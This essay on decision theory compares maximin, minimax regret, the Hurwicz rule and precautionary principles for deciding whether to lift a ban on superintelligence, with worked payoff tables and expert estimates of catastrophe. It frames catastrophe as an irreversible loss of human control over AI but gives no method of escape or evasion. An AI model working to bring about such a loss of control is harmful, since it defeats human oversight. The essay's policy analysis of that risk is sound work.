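# Maximin, minimax regret and precautionary rules for irreversible AI catastrophe

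## The decision to lift a ban when the odds of catastrophe are in dispute

The standard advice in decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, is to weight each possible result by its probability and take the option with the best average. This is of little use when nobody knows the probabilities or when well-informed people disagree widely about them, and around 1950 statisticians and economists began to propose other rules for such cases. Maximin compares options by their worst cases. Minimax regret compares them by how far each could fall short of the best choice, and the Hurwicz rule compares them by a weighted average of their worst and best cases. The precautionary principle, used by lawyers and treaty negotiators, is a looser counterpart that concerns acting against a grave threat before anyone has proved the harm.

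These rules bear on proposals to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed such a ban in the United States, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Suppose a ban is in force and one authority, perhaps a national regulator or a treaty body, has the power to lift it. The authority can permit developers to build superintelligence now, or it can wait, keeping the ban and reconsidering it later.

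### Why the two mistakes differ

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and joined its board in September 2026. Axios reports that he expects a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without better alignment than exists today. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of such a loss "in the very near term". If he is right, an authority that keeps a ban by mistake can usually lift it the next year, but it cannot undo the catastrophe if lifting the ban was the mistake.

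A ban on superintelligence is usually reversible, but not always. People die during the wait, some of them from diseases that superintelligence might have helped to cure, and lifting the ban later does not help them. The chance to build the technology may also disappear. A war or a pandemic could destroy the industry and expertise it depends on, or the ban could become entrenched in institutions that no later government manages to dismantle. A catastrophe such as a war or pandemic is not far-fetched. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, and the chance of one caused by AI at less than 5%. An authority can also keep renewing a temporary ban, and a ban renewed every year for a century has much the same effect as a permanent one.

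### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How the authority should choose depends on what it knows about the odds. In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A life insurer faces risk, because its records show roughly how many sixty-year-olds die in a year.

Uncertainty is bounded when the evidence limits a probability to a range, called the probability range, but gives no reason to prefer any figure within it. For example, an engineer might be able to show only that a dam's chance of failing is between 1% and 5%. Under full Knightian uncertainty, the evidence rules out nothing between 0 and 100%. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) treats "ambiguity", "deep uncertainty" and "Knightian uncertainty" as names for the same condition. "Deep uncertainty"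 is the most convenient term because it covers both the bounded and the full case. In both, people can name the possible outcomes, but they do not know the probabilities or cannot agree on them.

Ignorance is worse than disputed odds, because people cannot even list the possible outcomes. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) contrast AI with drug regulation in *Dark Speculation*. A regulator who worries that a new drug harms the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. They argue that many potential harms from the most advanced AI have neither happened nor been imagined, and that analysts make this ignorance worse by inferring future dangers only from past ones.

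Formal decision rules are limited because, as Dominitz and Manski point out, the decision maker has to specify the possible states of the world in advance, and so cannot account for states nobody has thought of. An authority choosing between permitting and waiting can partly avoid this problem by using a very coarse list of states. A single entry for "catastrophe" can cover every way control might be lost, including ways nobody has foreseen. But a list this coarse hides outcomes that are neither triumph nor ruin.

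### The spread of expert estimates

One of the largest collections of estimates comes from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. Kauk then put the same question to 241 language models. Their answers varied far less, with a median of 10%, but he does not treat this as independent evidence because the models probably reproduce published polls and other text from their training data.

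Prominent individuals are even further apart. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers it effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) starts from this contrast. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios lists his figure alongside the 10–20% given by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, and the 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives to things going "really, really badly".

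Some of this spread arises because the questions differ. "Really badly" can include outcomes short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts over three rounds and counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. Estimates also depend on the time horizon. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats catastrophe as a hazard, a chance per month that accumulates, so that a total hazard of *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). A steady hazard of 1% a month gives a probability of about 11% over a year and about 70% over ten years, so two people who agree on the monthly hazard can still give very different estimates if they consider different periods.

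Another mismatch, which may be the most important one for a ban, is that the authority needs the probability of catastrophe *if it lifts the ban*, while most published figures concern the future as a whole, including whatever bans and safeguards the forecaster expects. A low figure may therefore partly reflect confidence that governments will not lift bans too early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, comes closest to providing the probability the authority needs. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and a 10% chance if it progresses fast enough to match or surpass the best humans by 2030. Even these estimates are conditional on the speed of progress, not on the lifting of a ban.

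Better questions would narrow the gap but probably not close it. Forecasters can estimate the risk of car accidents or house fires by counting past cases. The 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that AI extinction has no reference class, meaning no set of past events similar enough to count. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are not evidence about whether people could control a superintelligent system. Nobody has watched an asteroid impact end a civilisation either, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from their size and frequency, because the same physics governs large ones.

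Track records can't show whom to trust either. The essay compares two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports anything below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of having the better score. A good record on elections is therefore no evidence that a forecaster can tell a 1% danger from a one-in-a-million danger.

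The essay uses these points to argue against burdensome restrictions based on speculative numbers. It makes a strong case that no single figure deserves official standing, but the same conclusion means that an authority with a ban already in place has no reliable figure showing that lifting it would be safe. Hinton himself calls 10% "not unreasonable", and Harford quotes him as adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

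### What expected value needs

An option's expected value is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that if research cuts the probability of extinction by 0.1%, it saves more than eight million lives in expectation, given a world population of just over eight billion. This calculation requires only the change in the probability, but choosing between permitting and waiting requires the probability itself.

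The table below gives invented payoffs from 0 (catastrophe) to 100 (a superintelligence that works out well). Waiting scores 40 in both columns because how the system would have behaved doesn't matter if nobody builds it.

| | If built now, it would be safe | If built now, it would cause catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Permit** | 100 | 0 |
| **Wait** | 40 | 40 |

If the probability of catastrophe is 5%, the median answer among the surveyed researchers, permitting is worth 0.95 × 100 = 95 and beats waiting. At 70%, the 95th percentile of their answers, permitting is worth 30 and loses. The break-even probability for this table is 60%. If the whole range of probabilities lay on one side of break-even, the authority could decide without settling on a number. When the range straddles break-even, each expert's estimate favors one option, but the range as a whole doesn't determine which one the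 authority should choose.

Averaging the experts' estimates may not settle the decision, because the median and the mean can favour different choices. Suppose the authority values the world under the ban at 90 instead of 40, so that break-even falls to 10%. The researchers' median of 5% then favours permitting, while their mean of 16.2% favours waiting. Expected value doesn't determine which to use. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Charles Manski calls the underlying problem "dueling certitudes", meaning contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. He would rather have researchers report the range that credible assumptions support than pick one assumption and get an exact answer.

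### Four rules for unknown odds

All the alternatives first discard any dominated option, meaning one that is never better than some other option and is sometimes worse. Neither row of the table is dominated. Dominitz and Manski write that beyond this step there are reasonable ways to proceed but no single best one.

The statistician Abraham Wald studied *maximin* in a 1950 book. Under this rule, the authority chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest. Permitting can yield 0, while waiting yields at least 40, so the authority waits.

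Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, thought it too pessimistic to consider only the worst cases. Under *minimax regret*, the authority calculates how far each option falls short of the best option in the same circumstances, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Permitting falls short by 40 if catastrophe follows, and waiting falls short by 60 if the system would have been safe, so here the authority permits.

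Also in 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best payoffs. Under the *Hurwicz rule*, the weight on the worst case, usually written α, represents how pessimistic the decision maker is. Permitting scores 100 × (1 − α) and waiting scores 40, so an authority with α = 0.8 waits (20 against 40) and one with α = 0.3 permits (70 against 40). When α = 1, the rule is the same as maximin.

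The *equal-probability rule*, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats every listed state as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Permitting then averages 50 and waiting averages 40, so the authority permits. The rule's weakness is that its result depends on how the authority divides up the states. If the authority splits "catastrophe" into extinction and permanent disempowerment, each with a payoff of 0, the average for permitting drops to 33 and the authority waits, even though it has learned nothing new about AI.

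The payoffs are made up, so none of these verdicts shows what a real authority should do. If the payoff for waiting were 80 instead of 40, minimax regret and the equal-probability rule (on the original two states) would also favour waiting. The table does show that people can agree on every payoff, admit the same lack of knowledge, and still disagree about the ban because they use different rules.

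### The precautionary principle

Officials rarely cite Wald or Savage and are more likely to cite the precautionary principle. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations environment conference. It states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

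Under the Rio wording, a government may not cite lack of proof as its reason for delay, but it may still decline to act for another reason, such as cost. Applied to superintelligence, this wording would permit the authority to keep its ban without proof of danger, but would also leave it free to lift the ban. Other versions of the precautionary principle require action. The Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, calls for precautionary measures when an activity raises threats of harm, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. Under such a version, the authority would have to keep the ban for as long as the threat remained credible.

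*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) formalizes an argument for precaution when one option has well-understood consequences and the other depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks alone will make the second option look better than it is. The paper therefore adds to the named states a residual state for everything nobody has named, with a weight for how seriously to take it. Under the minimax-regret form of the test, the decision maker takes the safe option if the risky option's largest weighted regret in the residual state exceeds the safe option's largest weighted regret across the named states. Permitting superintelligence fits the description of the risky option well. It is less clear that waiting has well-understood consequences, because nobody has much experience of a worldwide ban on a technology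 this valuable lasting for decades.

Three questions about a rule matter most to an authority that already has a ban in force. Does the rule keep the ban in place forever, whatever anyone learns? Does it give a usable exit condition, meaning an observable finding or event, stated in advance, that ends the ban? Or does it leave the choice open, so that the authority could cite the rule whether it lifts the ban or waits?

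## When each rule would lift the ban: a worked example

Two numbers for the stakes are enough to compare permitting with waiting. Count the world under the ban as 0. Let *B* be what a successful launch adds to that world, and *L* what a catastrophe takes away from it. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, permitting has an expected value of

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* = *B* − *p*(*B* + *L*).

Waiting is worth 0, so permitting comes out ahead whenever *p* is below the break-even probability

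*p*\* = *B* / (*B* + *L*).

In the earlier table, *B* was 60 and *L* was 40, which gave a break-even of 60%. Only their ratio matters, so this example uses *B* = 1 and *L* = 9, meaning that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a success is good.

Dominitz and Manski's *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) credits the formula to Pauker and Kassirer, who derived it in 1975 for doctors choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively. A surgeon who removes a tumor without knowing whether it is malignant accepts guaranteed side effects to rule out the worst case. An authority that keeps a ban makes a similar trade. Doctors use such thresholds routinely. One American guideline advises them to consider preventive drugs once a patient's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer passes 1.66%.

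The doctor only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold, and can often tell from the records of earlier patients. An authority deciding on superintelligence has no such records. Suppose its evidence shows only that *p* lies between *a* and *b*. The rules then lead to different decisions only if *p*\* is also in that range.

### Three thresholds

Maxmin expected value requires the authority to judge each option by the least favorable probability in the range. The value of permitting falls steadily as *p* rises, so the least favorable probability is always *b*, where permitting is worth *B* − *b*(*B* + *L*). This is at least 0 only if

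*b* ≤ *p*\*.

The lower end of the range does not affect the result. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) attributes the rule to the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler and describes it as suitable for a regulator who wants a conclusion that holds for every probability the evidence still allows. The paper adds that the rule can be too conservative when the range is broad or includes extreme values.

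For minimax regret, the authority compares itself with someone who knows the true *p*. If it permits and *p* turns out to be above break-even, it falls short by (*p* − *p*\*)(*B* + *L*), which is largest at *b*. If it waits and *p* is below break-even, it falls short by (*p*\* − *p*)(*B* + *L*), which is largest at *a*. It permits when the first of these maximum regrets is no bigger than the second, so when *b* − *p*\* ≤ *p*\* − *a*. Rearranged, the condition is

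(*a* + *b*)/2 ≤ *p*\*.

Only the midpoint of the range matters. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, reaches a similar result for a choice between an existing policy and an untried one. A planner who minimizes maximum regret makes the same choice as one who maximizes expected value with the midpoint as a best guess. So for this kind of decision, minimax regret is closer to ordinary expected value than it looks, because it in effect uses the midpoint as the missing probability.

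The Hurwicz rule was designed for outcomes, but it works just as well on expected values. Write *h* for the weight on the worst case. The authority averages the value of permitting at *b*, with weight *h*, and at *a*, with weight 1 − *h*. The average is at least 0 when

*hb* + (1 − *h*)*a* ≤ *p*\*.

At *h* = 1 this is the maxmin condition, and at *h* = ½ it is the minimax-regret condition. At *h* = 0 the authority lifts the ban if the most favorable probability in the range would justify doing so.

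With *B* = 1 and *L* = 9, the break-even probability is 10%. Suppose the probability range is 1–30%. At 30%, permitting is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, so the authority waits under maxmin. Its largest regret is 2 if it permits and 0.9 if it waits, so it also waits under minimax regret. Under the Hurwicz rule, it would permit only if its weight on the worst case were 0.31 or less.

Now suppose better evidence lowers the upper end of the range to 18%, and so the midpoint to 9.5%. Permitting is worth −0.8 at the upper end, so an authority using maximin still waits. But the largest regret from permitting is now 0.8, compared with 0.9 from waiting, so an authority using minimax regret lifts the ban.

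| Probability range | Midpoint | Maxmin expected value | Minimax regret | Largest *h* at which the Hurwicz rule favors permitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30% | 15.5% | wait | wait | 0.31 |
| 1–18% | 9.5% | wait | permit | 0.53 |
| 5–18% | 11.5% | wait | wait | 0.38 |
| 1–10% | 5.5% | permit | permit | 1 |
| 0–100% | 50% | wait | wait | 0.10 |

The second and third rows have the same worst case, but minimax regret favors permitting in one and waiting in the other. If the lowest credible estimate drops from 5% to 1%, waiting might mean giving up more, and that is enough to end the ban even though the highest estimate hasn't changed. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether missed benefits should count at all when the danger is this grave. A maxmin authority ignores them once the ban is the safer option.

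### Complete ignorance

When the evidence rules nothing out, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The least favorable probability then puts all the weight on the worst outcome. As *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) notes, judging options by their worst expected value becomes the same as judging them by their worst outcome, which is plain maximin. The condition *b* ≤ *p*\* would require a break-even probability of 100%, which is impossible if a catastrophe does any harm, so the authority never lifts the ban.

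Under minimax regret the midpoint is 50%, and the authority permits AI only if *B* is at least as large as *L*. It no longer needs to know anything about AI, only whether the world under the ban is closer in value to catastrophe or to success. In the original table, the ban was worth 40 out of 100, which is closer to catastrophe, so the authority permitted AI. When *L* is nine times *B*, the ban is closer to success, so the authority waits.

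The objection that maximin ignores evidence goes back to Savage, and *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) generalizes the argument. Suppose a planner must decide in advance how to respond to any data that arrive. In any state where the new policy is worse than the old one, the best response is to keep the old one. No plan can therefore guarantee more than the old policy provides in the worst of those states, and under fairly broad conditions a planner can get that guarantee while ignoring the data. The paper calls this a "no-data rule". In Manski's example, the data are the results of a referendum. He scores welfare from 0 to 1 and assumes that everybody votes for whichever policy would serve them better. A maximin planner keeps the status quo whatever the result. A planner using minimax regret adopts the new policy if its share of the vote exceeds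 current welfare, so a country at 0.7 would need more than 70% of the vote.

In the table, a maxmin authority lifts its ban once the range shrinks to 1–10%. But a safety test usually makes some values of *p* look implausible without ruling them out with certainty, so someone has to decide when a value is implausible enough to remove from the range. If nobody may remove any values, *b* stays the same and the ban remains.

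### Who sets the ends of the range

None of the thresholds depends on what most experts think, since all the estimates between *a* and *b* could shift within that range without changing the verdict. Anderson and Zachary (2022) make this criticism of minimax rules in general in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, a study of infrastructure planning. They argue that planners adopt these rules to avoid assigning arbitrary probabilities, but often make a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

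The estimates from the background section show how much that choice can matter. Suppose the authority uses the range from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The midpoint is 35%, so under minimax regret the authority permits if *L* is no more than about 1.9 times *B*. If it also includes Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99%, the midpoint rises to 49.5% and *L* can be hardly any larger than *B*, so one person's estimate outweighs those of more than a thousand researchers. The effect is stronger under maxmin, where the survey range allows permitting when *L* is below about 0.43 times *B*, and the wider range only when *L* is below about 0.01 times *B*. The authority would need a reason to exclude Yampolskiy's estimate, but these rules were meant to avoid relying on reasons like "most people disagree with him".

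The ends also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two rival states that can each race toward superintelligence or pause, and they assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, and justify the higher figure by including outcomes such as a permanent loss of control. With break-even at 10%, a 5% risk would favor permitting and a 15% risk would favor waiting. But if the broader definition includes outcomes less bad than extinction, the average loss *L* is smaller and *p*\* is higher, so an authority that uses the broad definition for its probabilities and the narrow one for its losses will wait too often.

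Disputes about the stakes are no easier to resolve. Roussel and colleagues set the benefit of a safe win at 1 and assume the loss from catastrophe is larger, but they leave its size open and study what each state would do at different values. At their 15%, an authority facing the simple choice here would permit as long as *L* was less than about 5.7 times *B*. Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether *L* is below that threshold, and no experiment would settle it.

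One way to avoid the problem is to leave out the benefits. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a regulator has to commit to a plan for dividing computing power without knowing how the technology works. The regulator works out how far each plan's probability of catastrophe could exceed that of a fully informed choice, and picks the plan with the smallest maximum excess. The paper measures regret in percentage points of catastrophe, so it needs no value for *B* or *L*. This is workable when every plan eventually leads to advanced AI, and the paper assumes that development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The same measure would keep a safe ban in force permanently if it were applied to the choice between permitting and waiting, because waiting would never add any risk.

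Manski proposes that society decide what counts as welfare and researchers decide which states of the world are possible. In the example, a legislature would set *B* and *L*, and scientists would set *a* and *b*. This is sensible, but it assumes that scientists have a method for deciding what is possible. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* concedes that decision theory doesn't provide one. The paper instead treats possibility as a matter of degree. Each candidate probability gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the authority multiplies the regret at that probability by its weight before finding the maximum.

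If the range is again 1–30%, with full weight on everything up to 18% and a weight of 0.4 on anything above it, the regret of 2 at the top of the range counts as 0.8. That is less than the regret of 0.9 from waiting, so the authority lifts the ban. At a weight of 0.5, it counts as 1 and the authority waits. A fringe estimate no longer decides the matter simply by being on the list, but the decision now depends on whether the weight is 0.4 or 0.5, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would distinguish the two. The paper leaves open whether real decision makers will find such weights useful.

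The same repair does not work for maximin. If all payoffs are positive, a weight of 0 turns the payoff in an impossible state into 0, which makes that state the worst. States the authority has ruled out could then determine its choice.

Anderson and Zachary describe a less demanding approach, in which planners rank scenarios by likelihood without putting numbers on them. An authority that was sure only that catastrophe is no more likely than success could cap *b* at 50%. In the example, that cap would still be far too high to lift the ban, but people might agree on the claim behind it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* recommends fixing the decision rule before anyone sees the results. With a range of 1–18%, an authority free to choose afterward could justify either verdict by picking between maxmin and minimax regret.

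### Danger during the ban

So far waiting has been perfectly safe. Suppose instead that a catastrophe of the same size could happen under the ban, perhaps because someone builds superintelligence in secret or because a war breaks out that the technology would have helped to prevent. Let its probability be anything from 0 up to *q*. In the worst case waiting is now worth −*qL*, and a maxmin authority permits when *B* − *b*(*B* + *L*) ≥ −*qL*, or

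*b* ≤ (*B* + *qL*) / (*B* + *L*).

At *q* = 5% the threshold rises from 10% to 14.5%, which is still too low to end the ban when the range is 1–18%. Ending it would require a *q* of about 8.9%. The threshold for minimax regret rises by half as much, so the midpoint of the range must be no higher than 12.25% for that rule to lift the ban.

Only dangers that a launch would remove belong in *q*. A pandemic that is equally likely with or without a launch adds the same risk to both options, so it gives no reason to permit the launch.

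If extinction is possible under both options, plain maximin gives the authority no verdict, because it ignores how likely outcomes are and both options have the same worst outcome, −*L*. Anderson and Zachary describe a closely related problem, in which one disaster scenario is terrible under every option. A planner who considers only worst outcomes will choose whichever option is slightly less terrible in that scenario, even if it does much worse in all the others. Minimax regret avoids this because it subtracts unavoidable losses. In their small simulation, with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs drawn at random between 0 and 1, minimizing the worst regret gave a slightly lower average cost (0.329) than minimizing the worst cost (0.343).

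Minimax regret also gives an odd result in this case. If nothing is known about the risk of either option, the largest possible regret from permitting is *L*, when a launch causes a catastrophe that the ban would have avoided. The largest possible regret from waiting is *B* + *L*, which is always larger, when a catastrophe happens under the ban but a launch would have gone well. When the ban was assumed safe and *L* was nine times *B*, total ignorance of the launch's risk led the authority to wait. Once it concedes that extinction is also possible under the ban, with no estimate of how likely, the same rule leads it to permit.

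### Farber's α-precautionary principle

Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed a version of the Hurwicz rule for regulators in *Uncertainty* (*Environmental Law Reporter*, 2012) and called it the α-precautionary principle. He was concerned with fat-tailed risks, where extreme outcomes are rare but much more likely than on a bell curve. Data seldom include these extremes, so nobody can measure how quickly the probabilities fall as outcomes get worse. Farber suggested ignoring outcomes beyond some plausible worst case and giving that case a heavy weight, α, to compensate for the worse ones left out.

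Officials would have to identify the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, then decide how pessimistic to be in balancing the two. Farber sees it as an advantage that politicians and the public can understand these questions, whereas technical analysis tends to hide the value judgments. He adds that the White House budget office could publish benchmark values of α, so that agencies don't apply different degrees of pessimism without explaining why.

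He applies the principle to climate change. He takes the worst case of doing nothing to be the collapse of the world economy, a loss of $1,000 trillion, and the best case to be a $1 trillion gain from mild warming. Even an extreme optimist with α = 0.01 would then put the cost of inaction at about $9 trillion, enough to justify a serious effort to cut emissions. (The source he cites gives the loss as 10^16 dollars, ten times what he uses. With the right figure, the cost is about $99 trillion and his conclusion is stronger.) For nanotechnology, he would restrict some uses and fund safety research but not hold back development, because the possible benefits are so large.

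Superintelligence resembles Farber's climate case in its worst outcome and his nanotechnology case in its best, so the decision depends heavily on α. Permitting scores (1 − α)*B* − α*L*. This is the expected-value formula with α in place of *p*, so the authority permits when α is at most *p*\*, which is 10% in the example. People who could not agree on the probability of catastrophe must now agree on a degree of pessimism instead. Farber would call α a value judgment, but he also quotes Nicholas Stern's remark that the weight may reflect a "hunch" about which probabilities are more plausible. To the extent that it does, people choosing α are still disputing the probability of catastrophe.

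### Very large and infinite losses

Farber's cut-off also keeps the worst case finite, which the formula for *p*\* requires. Break-even is 1% if *L* is 99 times *B*, and 0.1% if *L* is 999 times *B*. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could easily put *L* at a million times *B*, and a maxmin authority would then keep the ban until *b* fell to about one in a million. An authority relying on forecasts could never tell whether this condition for lifting the ban had been met, because forecasters' track records can't distinguish a 1% danger from a one-in-a-million danger.

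As *L* grows without limit, *p*\* shrinks toward 0. If *L* is infinite, any positive probability of catastrophe makes the expected value of permitting infinitely negative, however good a success would be. The ban could end only if someone proved catastrophe impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) discusses Pascal's Wager, which has the same structure with an infinite reward in place of an infinite loss. Both cases violate continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility. Here, continuity requires that some gamble between success and catastrophe be exactly as good as the ban. The break-even probability defines that gamble, but an infinite loss leaves no such probability, because permitting is better than keeping the ban at *p* = 0 and infinitely worse at any *p* above 0.

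An infinite loss doesn't reliably favor the ban either. If there is any chance of the same catastrophe while the ban lasts, both options have an expected value of minus infinity, so expected value can't rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several repairs, including number systems with infinities of different sizes, which make a 5% chance of an infinite loss worse than a 2% chance. The authority would then choose whichever option had the lower probability of catastrophe, and the benefits of superintelligence would matter only in a tie. The finite formula gives nearly the same rule when *L* is very large, because the maxmin threshold (*B* + *qL*)/(*B* + *L*) approaches *q* as *L* grows.

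Others argue for treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. This restores an exit condition, since the ban could end once *b* fell below the cut-off. But the payoffs no longer help determine where the cut-off should be, so an authority that picked one in a thousand would need some other argument for not picking one in a million.

### What the example leaves out

The example has only two options. Manski shows that when a planner can give different treatments to different parts of a population, minimax regret leads the planner to divide the population between them. With a range of 1–18%, about 53% would get the riskier option. Dividing makes sense for patients, because a mistake harms only those who received the wrong treatment, but a superintelligence that escaped control in one country would endanger every country. Intermediate options, such as permitting a single closely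 supervised project, are more realistic, although under minimax regret adding a third option can change the choice between the first two.

The formulas also treat *p* as unaffected by the decision. Dominitz and Manski make the corresponding assumption about illness, which is reasonable in that case because choosing surgery does not change whether a tumor was malignant. But an authority that lifts a ban can attach conditions, and a launch after two years of mandatory testing may well have a different *p* from a launch tomorrow.

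Finally, the example assumes that the authority chooses only once. Counting the ban as 0 leaves out the chance to permit later, which might be quite valuable if the authority learns something in the meantime, so the thresholds are too favorable to permitting. It also leaves out the possibility that each year of waiting does more harm than the last, for instance because the computing power needed to build superintelligence in secret keeps getting cheaper. That omission makes the thresholds too favorable to waiting.

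## Which principles of consistent choice each rule breaks

Maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule can lead to different decisions on the same ban, so an authority needs a reason to choose one. One approach is to list the properties that any sensible rule should have and check which rules have them all. The mathematician John Milnor (1951) did this for the RAND Corporation in *Games Against Nature*, and published the final version in 1954. No rule can meet all ten of his conditions.

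### Milnor's conditions

Five of the conditions cause no trouble. The rule must rank all the options, and if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C (transitivity). An option with a higher payoff in every state must rank higher. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, must not change the ranking, and a tiny change in the payoffs must not overturn a clear preference. Finally, relabeling the states must not change the ranking (symmetry). Eric Maskin describes symmetry as part of an attempt to capture what ignorance means. Someone who knows nothing about two states has no reason to care which of them brings the good result.

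Maximin, minimax regret, the Hurwicz rule and the equal-probability rule all meet these five. Four others separate them.

| Condition | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz | Equal-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option does not reorder the others | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Adding the same bonus to every option in one state changes nothing | no | yes | no | yes |
| Splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | no |
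| The average of two equally good options is no worse than either | yes | yes | no | yes |

Maximin violates the bonus condition, the least familiar of these principles. Suppose unrelated good fortune adds 50 to both payoffs in the catastrophe column of the original table. The worst payoff from permitting rises from 0 to 50, while the worst from waiting is still 40. A maximin authority therefore switches from waiting to permitting, even though the difference between the two options' payoffs is unchanged in each column.

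No rule gets four yeses because the first two conditions in the table conflict with the third. Take two options that pay (100, 0) and (40, 60) in two states. Subtracting 40 from both in the first state leaves (60, 0) and (0, 60), which are mirror images, so by symmetry they tie. The same reasoning makes any two options with equal totals tie, which leads to the equal-probability rule. But splitting a state in two counts its payoff twice in the total, so this rule violates the third condition.

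Gustafsson's *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (2022) proves a related result without the bonus condition. If plan A succeeds only in state 1 and plan B only in state 2, they tie by symmetry. Now split state 2 into two identical states and add a plan C.

| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Plan B** | 0 | 100 | 100 |
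| **Plan C** | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If splitting a state makes no difference, A and B still tie. B and C also tie, because C is B with the payoffs in states 1 and 2b swapped. So A and C must tie, even though C does as well as A in two states and better in the third.

A and C tie under maximin and the Hurwicz rule, since each has a worst payoff of 0 and a best payoff of 100. An authority could first rule out A because C dominates it, but then C beats A while B ties with both, so the ranking is no longer transitive. Gustafsson uses the proof to defend the equal-probability rule, arguing that every plausible rule shares its sensitivity to how people divide up the states. This seems right, but an authority cannot use it to work out how many separate ways AI could go wrong. Gustafsson considers treating two states as distinct only when some possible option would turn out differently in them, and admits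 that this would probably produce an enormous number of states.

The tie between A and C also affects when a ban can end. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes a theorem that Hurwicz proved in 1951 and later tidied up with Kenneth Arrow. If splitting and relabelling states don't change the ranking of options, and an option that does at least as well in every state never ranks lower, then only the best and worst payoffs can affect the ranking. Safety research that turned plan A into plan C would remove one of two ways to fail, but the authority would still rank the two plans equally. Such research would bring the authority no closer to lifting the ban until someone had removed the last ruinous state on the list.

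### Regret and the list of options

Minimax regret avoids some of these problems but makes the choice depend on the *menu* of available options. Suppose permitting superintelligence is worth 10 if it would be safe and −8 if it would be unsafe, while the ban is worth 0 either way. The maximum regret is 8 for permitting and 10 for the ban, so the authority permits. Then somebody proposes a third option, which is to keep the ban and fund a large safety research programme. This is worth −1 if superintelligence would be safe, because the money was wasted, and 5 if it would be unsafe.

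| | Safe | Unsafe | Largest regret with two options | Largest regret with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Permit** | 10 | −8 | 8 | 13 |
| **Ban** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Ban plus research** | −1 | 5 | | 11 |

The authority now keeps the plain ban. It has rejected the research programme, but adding that option changed its choice between the other two. If the plain ban were compared with either rival alone, it would lose (its largest regret is 10 against 8 for permitting, and 5 against 1 for the research programme).

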